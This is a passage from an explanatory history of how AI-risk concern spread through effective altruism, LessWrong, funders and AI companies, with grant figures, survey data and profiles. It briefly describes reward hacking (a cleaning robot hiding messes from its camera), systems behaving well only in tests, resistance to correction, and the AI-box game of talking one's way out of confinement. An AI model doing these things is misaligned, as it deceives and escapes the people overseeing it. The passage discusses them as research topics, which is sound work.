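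One review then led Open Philanthropy to raise its yearly funding for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million, about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher, whom the funder did not name, wrote very positively about MIRI's "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the staff sceptical, but the review strengthened the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

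GiveWell would not have recommended a malaria charity just because one reviewer admired it, but hits-based giving allows a funder to make a grant on that basis, since a small chance of a great success may outweigh several moderate opinions. The same reasoning can justify many weak projects, so the quality of the reviewer's judgement matters a great deal.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this role than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

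Open Philanthropy thought its work would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon. In that case, a leading AI research company would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed the two strongest candidates. A funder with a seat inside such a company could encourage safety research there, learn what was happening, and respond to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

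Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might be dangerous in the wrong hands. By 2017, it no longer saw any clear disagreement, though it expected some might arise later.

General support for OpenAI could bring the danger closer, because most of its work consisted of making AI more capable. The write-ups of the first MIRI grant and the Future of Life Institute grant each have a section on risks and reservations, but the OpenAI write-up has no such section and doesn't discuss this possibility. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

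Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important. It is much harder to know whether the grant made OpenAI safer, because that requires guessing what the company would have done without Karnofsky on its board. OpenAI had other large donors and might have raised more money from them instead.

### Conflicts of interest

The largest of these grants went to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

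Amodei was also one of the friends whose opinions had shaped Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. He had helped review the applications to the Future of Life Institute, and he was one of the four advisers who assessed MIRI. He had also worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 article on expected value. A mistake of his could therefore have affected several decisions that looked independent, though none of this shows that his advice was bad.

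Many applicants for the Future of Life Institute's grants also knew GiveWell staff. Five had current or past ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead had worked. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell analyst, and its new director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell employees. The Centre for Effective Altruism submitted two proposals while Beckstead was one of its trustees. An independent panel chose the winners, which reduced the risk of favouritism in that competition.

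Karnofsky defended such ties in "Hits-Based Giving". He wrote that he lived and spent time with people who shared his values, and that they were often the people whose advice he valued most. If he excluded his friends, he argued, he might miss some of the very few projects that would account for most of the good he did. His remedies were to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best opposing arguments, and consult staff who had no such ties.

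This is a reasonable answer in a small field, where almost everyone with relevant knowledge knew everyone else. It is less reassuring from a funder that has chosen to do without strong evidence, expert agreement and a case the public can check. Outsiders then have to trust the staff's judgement, and personal ties are a common reason to doubt it.

According to a note added to "Hits-Based Giving", Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly in August 2017 about personal relationships with the organisations it supported. It also removed most of its old disclosures from its website, but kept the one about OpenAI.

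### How much the funding changed the field

Before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk, the field had very little money. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had to divide a similar budget between AI and other existential risks. In 2015, applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million. Requesting money is easy, but the total suggests that many researchers would work on the subject if someone paid them.

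Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million by that October. Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley and MIRI made up about $7.2 million of that. The OpenAI grant was four times the $7.5 million total.

Later grants to the same recipients were larger. MIRI received a two-year grant of $2,652,500 in 2019 and a grant of $7,703,750 in 2020, the second of which was more than six times everything it had raised in 2014. In January 2021 Russell's centre received a second five-year grant, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists as $11,955,246, about twice the first.

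Open Philanthropy continued to fund other causes alongside AI risk. By November 2021 it had given more than $130 million to criminal justice reform in the United States. That month it announced that it was substantially increasing its spending on global health and wellbeing, and that other grants in that area would still have to meet the standard set by GiveWell's recommended charities.

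## How members of these communities came to take up AI risk

Karnofsky took about nine years to change his mind about AI risk, with help from his staff and a circle of AI researchers. Few other members of the two communities had such help. Some read about AI on LessWrong and went to work for MIRI. Others started by giving to charities for the poor and turned to AI after joining effective altruism. Students often came across the subject through a university group or career advice from 80,000 Hours. Many people took more than one of these routes, since a LessWrong reader could also have taken a giving pledge and run a student group.

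### From LessWrong to MIRI

Many readers found LessWrong through fiction. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online story in which Harry, whose adoptive father is a scientist, studies magic by experiment. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 262 of 1,195 respondents (22 per cent) said that the story had brought them to the site, and in 2014 385 of 1,503 (about 26 per cent) said so. Of all respondents to the 2014 survey, 28 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which contain much of the case for AI risk.

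Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, described his path in "The Mechanics of My Recent Productivity", a LessWrong post from January 2014. He had decided at fourteen to save the world and spent nine years on other ideas without coming across existential risk or the intelligence explosion. Then he read the Sequences. After taking some time to come to terms with what they implied, he began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics. In December 2013 MIRI invited him to the first two days of a research workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. They did, and MIRI made him a research associate.

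Yudkowsky had hoped to find researchers this way when he started writing about reasoning. But Soares was already looking for a cause of that size, and most readers did much less than he did. In 2014, respondents to LessWrong's survey rated MIRI's mission an average of 3.9 out of 5 and its effectiveness 3.2. At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR.

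By 2014, 109 of the survey's respondents had attended a CFAR workshop, where they spent several days with people who often knew the AI argument well. In July 2015, CFAR ran a three-week summer fellowship for MIRI that combined lessons in reasoning with research problems in AI safety.

One LessWrong reader used the 2014 survey to check whether people who had attended CFAR judged their own knowledge more accurately. Respondents had answered ten quiz questions and estimated their chance of being right on each. On average they expected 4.79 correct answers and got 4.40. The 91 people in this analysis who had attended a full workshop expected 4.42 and got 4.27, so they were less overconfident. However, respondents with high test scores had the same small gap, and CFAR may have attracted people who were already careful.

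LessWrong also led many people to effective altruism. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked 813 self-described members where they had first heard of the movement. LessWrong came first with 255 people, ahead of friends (119) and Giving What We Can (82). That figure is probably too high, because the surveyors posted their link on LessWrong, which brought in 288 respondents, while GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can did not share it on their websites. Still, when 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members, LessWrong came second, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, so where the link was posted can't explain the whole result.

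### From giving to AI

People who came to effective altruism through giving had to start by accepting that they owed something to strangers abroad, which could itself take years. Levov was working on a farm when he heard Singer's story of the drowning child in a talk by Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought of so many objections that he stopped listening, and he and his friends argued against the idea on a walk through the farm's garden. He tried to forget it, but it kept bothering him, and in October 2025 he attended an Effective Altruism Global conference in New York.

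The next step, from helping strangers abroad to worrying about AI, put off some existing members. Beckstead and Karnofsky both took that step after working on global poverty. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) gives the more recent example of Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was sceptical when AI became one of the movement's main causes. "It was even a little bit off-putting to me," he said at the New York conference in 2026. He now believes that he was completely wrong, and that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without the people who raised it early. AFP doesn't report what changed his mind, though the progress of AI by 2026 could have done so.

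Many members had made a similar change by 2019. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of the 784 who had changed and described their earlier cause, 57 per cent named global poverty and 11 per cent climate change. Those who had left global poverty moved to many different causes. AI risk was their most common new top priority, but well under half chose it.

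### From career advice to a job

In its early years, 80,000 Hours was closely associated with earning to give. When Hurford and colleagues asked members about their career plans in 2014, 214 said they intended to earn to give, 166 to do research and 91 to work for a non-profit. The median age was 25, so many were young enough to change their plans.

According to EA Forum's history of the movement, the central organisations began to play down earning to give around 2015. Billionaires such as Moskovitz had committed large sums, so money seemed plentiful, but people able to do the work were scarce. AI safety needed relatively little money compared with global development, but it needed people with deep technical training. A computer science student who might once have been advised to join a bank and donate her salary could now be advised to work on AI safety herself. By 2019, AI and engineered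 diseases topped the 80,000 Hours list of urgent problems.

Rethink Priorities estimated that, after allowing for other differences, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their top cause, with a margin of 7 to 23 points. LessWrong members were 20 points more likely to choose it. People who had become involved through The Life You Can Save, which Singer founded, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty.

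These figures don't show that a coach or a website changed anyone's mind, because a student who already worries about AI has more reason to ask for coaching about it. The statistical model also accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in people's choices, so group membership is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

Student groups are harder to assess. In a 2014 survey by Hurford and colleagues, only 97 people said a local group had helped them become more involved, compared with 316 who credited LessWrong. The surveyors suspected that they had missed many people who belonged only to a student group. Such a group could introduce students to someone already working on AI risk. For example, Buck Shlegeris gave his talk on "personal cruxes" to Stanford's effective altruism club while he was working at MIRI.

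Neel Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge and later worked at Anthropic, recalls in "How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety" (2022) hearing that he had to work out his own view rather than join the field because cleverer people cared about it. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on AI safety. The advice was sensible, but his difficulty in judging the argument as a newcomer suggests that some people started on the career before examining the case for it.

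### What members feared and supported

LessWrong's surveys give the earliest figures on how many readers accepted the argument. In 2012, respondents could pick only one disaster as "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100".

| LessWrong survey | Responses | Unfriendly AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 8.2% |
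| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 7.5% |

Even on Yudkowsky's own site, only about one respondent in six or seven chose AI, and an engineered pandemic came first every time. One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. The reader added that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would probably have taken that as proof of groupthink.

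The question probably understates concern about AI. It covered only disasters up to 2100, but in 2014 the median respondent expected the singularity in 2090, and a quarter expected it in 2150 or later. Someone who thought superintelligence would arrive in 2120 and kill everyone had to name another disaster. The question also included disasters that humanity might survive, such as a pandemic that killed 95 per cent of people, so a respondent could choose a pandemic and still think AI was the greater existential risk.

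Hurford and colleagues asked effective altruists a looser question that year: "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" Of the 1,146 people who answered, 813 said yes, including eleven who had never heard the term "effective altruism". Of those 813, 54 per cent supported at least one cause concerned with the far future, and 71 per cent supported work on global poverty. Fewer, 332 (41 per cent), supported work on AI risk specifically, while 301 chose other existential risks and 233 chose other concerns about the far future.

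Respondents' donations were more lopsided than their stated preferences. In the survey, 211 respondents had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI.

The large number of LessWrong readers in the sample inflated these results less than one might expect. Of the people who arrived through LessWrong, 45.5 per cent supported work on existential risk, compared with 33.9 per cent of those the surveyors had contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues mark the differences between groups as statistically significant in a table but call them insignificant in the text. The gap between these two groups is probably real but modest. Concern about extinction had clearly spread beyond LessWrong by 2014.

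The surveyors also tried to check their sample against a random one. They wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250, and 28 replied. Of these, 39.3 per cent supported work on existential risk, almost the same share as among the 165 people who had come through the group's link. But 28 replies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 172 who did not reply may well have cared less about the movement.

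Later surveys used different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose one of five broad causes, and 41 per cent of 2,024 respondents chose the long-term future, more than any other. That category was much wider than AI. For instance, 46 per cent of those who had rated climate change a top priority chose it. On a more detailed list of causes, global poverty still received the most top-priority ratings, followed by climate change and AI risk.

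*EA Survey 2020* shows the trend better because it compares the average rating of each cause from year to year. Since 2015 the rating for global poverty had fallen steadily, while those for AI risk and animal welfare had risen. In a later survey, members said they would give, on average, 29.7 per cent of the movement's resources to global health and development, 23.2 per cent to AI risk, 18.7 per cent to farm animals and 16 per cent to other existential risks.

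### Whether the leaders moved first

One early member, who watched from a distance, remembers the leaders bringing about the shift to AI risk. In this account, a minority of ordinary members, mostly from LessWrong, had always thought AI supremely important, but the view was much more common at the Centre for Effective Altruism. From about 2015, people who held this view persuaded other leading figures one by one, including Karnofsky. The member also recalls hearsay on Facebook, around 2014, that some people at the centre saw global poverty as a way to draw people towards AI. The member says they had stopped following the movement closely by the time the shift gathered pace.

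The dates are evidence against a simple version of this account. In the 2014 sample, 41 per cent marked AI risk as a cause they supported. Open Philanthropy had not yet made a large grant for it, and Karnofsky was still investigating, so these members can't have been waiting for his 2016 announcement. But leaders could still have moved AI up the list of causes that members already supported.

Leaders could influence members' views because they decided which grants to make, who spoke at conferences and what career advisers recommended. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* and the next year's survey, more involved groups gave lower priority to global poverty and climate change and higher priority to AI and the long-term future. These results suggest that the people closest to the leaders took up these ideas first, as would be expected if ideas spread from leaders to members.

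The same pattern would appear even if the leaders had no influence. People who cared about AI found more relevant jobs, events and online discussions, so they had more reason to stay involved. A member who cared about malaria could donate to a recommended charity every year without ever attending an event. Members also count as highly engaged partly because they work in the movement, and many of its employers worked on long-term causes.

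Personal contact with leaders can't have been the main influence on most members either, at least early on. In the 2014 sample, 59 per cent had five or fewer friends in the movement. They would have come across the leaders' opinions mostly in writing, alongside the objections that other members posted.

In the later survey on dividing resources, respondents gave AI and other existential risks a larger share than the movement was estimated to have spent on them in 2019. According to the EA Forum, members' priorities changed slightly, and 34.3 per cent of funding went to long-term causes in 2022. Robinson told AFP that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years.

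The leaders probably did more to turn an existing minority interest in AI risk into jobs and institutions than to create that interest. How much they also changed members' minds is uncertain, because nobody asked leaders and members the same survey questions throughout the years when opinion was changing.

### Whether members changed their minds or were replaced

A movement's average opinion can change even if no member changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 members prioritise global poverty and 40 prioritise AI, and five years later the numbers are reversed. Perhaps 20 people were persuaded, or perhaps 20 people who prioritised global poverty left and 20 who already prioritised AI joined. A survey that records only the totals would give the same result in both cases, and *EA Survey 2020* warns about this.

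The best evidence that people were persuaded after joining comes from 2019, when Rethink Priorities asked whether the cause they had most prioritised when they first became involved was "different from the one you do now". Of those who chose the long-term future, 55 per cent had started with another priority. Across the whole sample, about 22 per cent of respondents had come to prioritise long-term causes after joining, slightly more than the roughly 18 per cent who already did when they joined.

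EA Forum reports the same 22 per cent as the share who had switched to the long-term future or existential risk. This figure combines two answers, because nobody was asked directly about that switch. Forty-two per cent had changed cause, and 53 per cent of those people picked the long-term future from the list of five. Someone who had moved from nuclear war to AI risk would count as a convert, although both belong to the long-term category, so the share who came from other kinds of cause may be somewhat lower.

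Another weakness is that people may misremember how they became interested. Someone who has worked on AI for five years may forget how little it interested her at first and so understate how much her views changed, or she may overstate the change because she enjoys telling the story of her conversion. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Surveys also miss the people who left, which is a bigger problem. Of 100 people who joined because of global poverty, for example, 20 might turn to AI over five years, 40 might stay as they were, and 40 might drift away because they no longer feel at home. A survey of the remaining 60 would show only that a third had changed their minds. Some members suspected that people had been leaving for this reason since before 2017. Measuring this would have required surveying the same people every year, including those who dropped out, and Rethink Priorities had no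 such data.

The arrival of newcomers who already favoured AI is a less convincing explanation for the whole change. Members who had switched causes had been in the movement for an average of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 for those who had not. The most engaged members were also the most likely to have switched. So a good part of the support for long-term causes came from people who had joined for something else and stayed. However, all of these surveys relied on volunteers, and people who still feel attached to a movement are more likely to fill in its questionnaires.

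### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, would have been hard to classify in surveys of this kind because he had known the argument for about a decade before he acted on it. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he left two months before his equity was due to vest and a week after moving from training models to research on making them safer.

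Talking Points Memo, an American political site, wrote that Coxon had spent his "formative years" among London's rationalists. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in Hindustan Times, places his time with them later, in his young adulthood. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford, and joined the rationalists after studying mathematics at Cambridge, when he lived at Newspeak House, a residential college in London where young people met to discuss technology and politics. So the community can't have introduced him to the idea of AI risk, though it may have kept him thinking about it.

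The book and the community did not make him a safety researcher at first. He tried commodity trading, then joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains most of its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. A friend tried to persuade him that this work could be dangerous, but he carried on, assuming that governments would slow the technology down if they had to. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

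Coxon's background also shows how hard it is to separate a community's influence from the kind of person it attracts. He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of the six members of his British team went on to work for AI laboratories. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and issued a warning of his own. Rationalist groups and AI companies drew on the same small supply of young mathematicians, so Coxon might well have joined OpenAI even if he had never visited Newspeak House.

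Some supporters of faster AI development called Coxon's resignation part of a plot, with help from effective altruists, to win stricter regulation. Coxon told the profile's reporters that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism. He has said that he relates to the rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

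## How the argument reached AI researchers and company founders

By the time Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had known the argument for years. Some had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, some had raised money from people who had, and one had shared a house with Karnofsky. The evidence for these links varies in quality. A founder who thanks someone for reading a draft was clearly in contact with them, but an investor's appearance at a conference doesn't show why he invested.

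### Tallinn and DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who spoke at the 2013 summit, is the clearest case. He read Yudkowsky's essays around 2009 and then arranged to meet him. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, reports that Yudkowsky's writings influenced Tallinn's views on AI and that Tallinn has given MIRI over a million dollars since 2015. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, giving about $200,000 in 2012 to start it.

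Tallinn was also an investor in the AI company DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors would fund research into general AI. That summer Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Peter Thiel was a major donor to the institute, and Hassabis has said that he went partly to meet Thiel and caught his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

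The institute therefore helped DeepMind find money, but this doesn't show that Thiel invested because he feared AI. He could have just expected a profit, and at the 2013 summit he argued that the world needed more new technology. Legg didn't need Yudkowsky to interest him in superintelligence. He has credited a book by Kurzweil with that, and he wrote his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of very intelligent machines under Marcus Hutter.

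In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had no part in founding DeepMind, so he is a much better source on the decision to start OpenAI than on DeepMind's funding.

### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk met Hassabis in 2012, two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and they talked about the danger from AI. Musk then invested in DeepMind, and said in June 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on the technology. On 3 August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He was already concerned about AI before the book came out, but it gave him an argument to cite, and his recommendation reached a huge audience. By January 2015 he was an adviser to Tallinn's centre at Cambridge, according to CSER (2015).

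In February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could kill us without being evil, just as we kill bacteria without ill will when we wash our hands. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

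Altman's second post proposed that governments regulate such systems. Regulators would watch the leading groups, and beyond a certain point developers might have to work on computers not connected to any network and have outsiders check parts of their code. He was not optimistic about these safeguards, because "humans will always be the weak link", and referred readers to the AI-in-a-box experiments, the game in which Yudkowsky had talked his way out of the box. He thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and, "especially", Dario Amodei.

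The central claims, the book and the box game all come from these communities, which is strong evidence that the argument reached Altman from them. He also cited his own experience as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had seen that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

Three months later Altman drew a different practical conclusion in an email to Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. In December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, which planned to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. They argued that if many people had powerful AI, no single owner could dominate the rest.

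Within a week, Scott Alexander attacked the plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world so afraid of one nation monopolizing atomic weapons that every household is sent instructions for building a bomb. Small construction mistakes set bombs off, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Wide distribution makes things worse if the main danger is an accident, as Alexander argued, because more people could cause one, but Musk and Altman had the better case if the main danger is a tyrant with the only powerful AI. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its most capable models.

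### The Amodeis

Dario Amodei had closer personal ties to effective altruism than Musk or Altman did. He had advised Karnofsky since 2011, and he reportedly signed Giving What We Can's pledge in its early years. The Standard reports that Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round. Another early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist who went to prison for fraud in 2024.

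Amodei now says he is not part of the movement. This can be true despite his ties to it, since effective altruism has no membership list and a person can live with its members, take the same pledge and share their worry about AI without accepting the label. The ties show that he knew the argument well and early, but not that they are the reason he believes it. He was also a researcher with his own view of how fast the technology was improving.

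### Puerto Rico

All these links run through a few rich or well-connected people. Most AI researchers had no such contact, and the Future of Life Institute tried to reach some of them directly by holding a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) gives the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organisers invited no journalists and barred people from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission. They wanted candour, probably because researchers who feared looking foolish would speak more freely in private.

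Tallinn paid for the event, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, which also names his Cambridge centre as a co-organiser. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015).

The participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include eleven people from Google or DeepMind, among them all three DeepMind founders, Google's general counsel and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon co-found OpenAI. Another eleven worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Soares and Ord. Musk and GiveWell's Howie Lempel also attended, as did senior academics such as Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich and Richard Sutton, along with economists, lawyers and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Robin Hanson, who disagreed with the argument, was also there.

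The programme covered both distant and immediate concerns, so a researcher could take part without believing that machines might kill everyone. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke about research on the safety of superintelligence, and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne spoke about automation and jobs.

### What the signatories agreed to

The participants left with a list of research priorities and a short open letter endorsing it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported more than 70 signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. The letter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions neither extinction nor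 superintelligence.

That wording helps explain why so many people could sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who had not been at the conference, signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, who thought the singularity was far off, and Oren Etzioni, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In November of that year, the magazine reported that many prominent researchers still found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Conn, who worked for the hosts, wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. A signature on so mild a letter is weak evidence that someone had changed their mind, but the letter did make the subject respectable to discuss.

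The longer document was bolder. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the problem into four parts:

- Verification: does the system meet its formal specification?
- Validity: does a system that meets the specification also avoid unwanted behaviour?
- Security: can it resist deliberate manipulation?
- Control: can people still correct it once it is running?

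Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will keep dumping and collecting the same dirt. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. The paperclip problem involves the same mistake, but here the consequences are minor and a programmer can see the mistake at once.

In a section on the long term, Russell and colleagues discussed instrumental convergence and called for research on machines that would accept correction. They argued that the chance of very capable AI need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, as with home insurance. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to avoid confident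 denial, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of very capable AI.

The communities influenced this document through its contributors and sources. János Kramár, who gave major input to the first draft along with Richard Mallah, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's predecessor in 2010. The document also cites Bostrom's book and at least eight papers with authors from MIRI.

### Musk's $10 million

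Musk announced a $10 million gift after the conference. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the institute's announcement, adding that he agreed with them. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement. Musk had been warning about AI for months, so the researchers hardly persuaded him, but their signatures let him present the gift as support for a scientific consensus.

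On 1 July, Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups would share $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. The average grant was about $190,000, enough to pay a student or a junior researcher for a few years. Most of Musk's money was for technical work, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. The competition drew in established scientists from outside the communities, including Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. It also funded people who already worked on the subject. The largest grant, about $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy.

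### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The first three were the friends whose forecasts Karnofsky had relied on, and one of the institute's grants supported Christiano. But they were based at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for people who trained neural networks. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and argued that people could discuss them productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

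They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot. The last column of the table adds an earlier concern that each one resembles.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier concern |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it is slower | Yudkowsky's wishing device, which ignores whatever the wish leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that its camera can't see it | A machine that triggers its own reward signal |
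| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | The difficulty of writing down everything people value |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Bostrom's fear that engineers may get only one attempt |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor | A system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards |

The vase shows what the restatement gained. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for finishing its job and loses 1 for a detour. It gets 10 points if it breaks the vase and 9 if it goes round, so it breaks the vase. A designer could subtract points for breakages, but would then have to list everything in the house that matters. The paper discusses a more general penalty on change:

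*score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)*

Here *d* measures how different two states of the world are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. If the baseline for comparison is the room as the robot found it, the robot also loses points when people move their own furniture, so it has a reason to stop them. A better baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but then somebody has to define "nothing", which is hard for a robot that is already carrying a tray. A student can program these versions and compare them within a week, which nobody could do with coherent extrapolated volition.

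None of the five problems in the restatement requires an intelligence explosion, and a researcher could work on them for a whole career while thinking Yudkowsky entirely wrong about extinction. The growth of this research is therefore good evidence that the communities' concerns entered machine learning, but not that researchers in the field accepted the communities' conclusion.

### Would it have spread anyway?

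AI researchers began to consider the subject before 2015 without much prompting from Oxford or LessWrong. Russell and colleagues cite a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, set up in 2008 under Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on it and on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems. Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI later listed loss of control among its topics. But the panel was responding to an idea that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had made famous, and neither the panel nor the Stanford study created a field of researchers working on the problem.

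In Russell's account, the communities played a modest part. The first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, already raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. In 1998 he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do, though he did not present it then as a defence against superintelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes concluding in 2013, while on sabbatical in Paris, that the field was wrong to aim at building machines that achieve fixed objectives. He might well have reached this conclusion without Yudkowsky, but he was already close to the communities by then. Nick Hay, one of his doctoral students, had a longstanding interest in systems that learn to share human values. Bostrom's book, the conference and Open Philanthropy's grant all followed within three years.

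Hinton heard Bostrom's side in 2015, but it did not persuade him to stop work. He remarked at a meeting in London that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in May 2023, he said that he had expected machines more intelligent than people to be 30 to 50 years away and no longer thought so. Large language models had changed his mind, and he had come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies can share whatever one of them learns.

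Bengio has written that he had known the arguments for years, partly through Russell's book, but began to take them seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, when he started to worry about his children's and grandchild's future.

The testimony of Hinton and Bengio suggests that many researchers would have become worried by 2023 even if nobody had written the Sequences. But people remember their own reasons better than the conversations that shaped them, and both men could draw on twenty years of worked-out arguments once they started looking. Moreover, ChatGPT came from OpenAI, and Altman says Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Without these communities, the product that alarmed Bengio might have appeared later or come from someone else, so we can't assume that other events would have been the same without their warnings.

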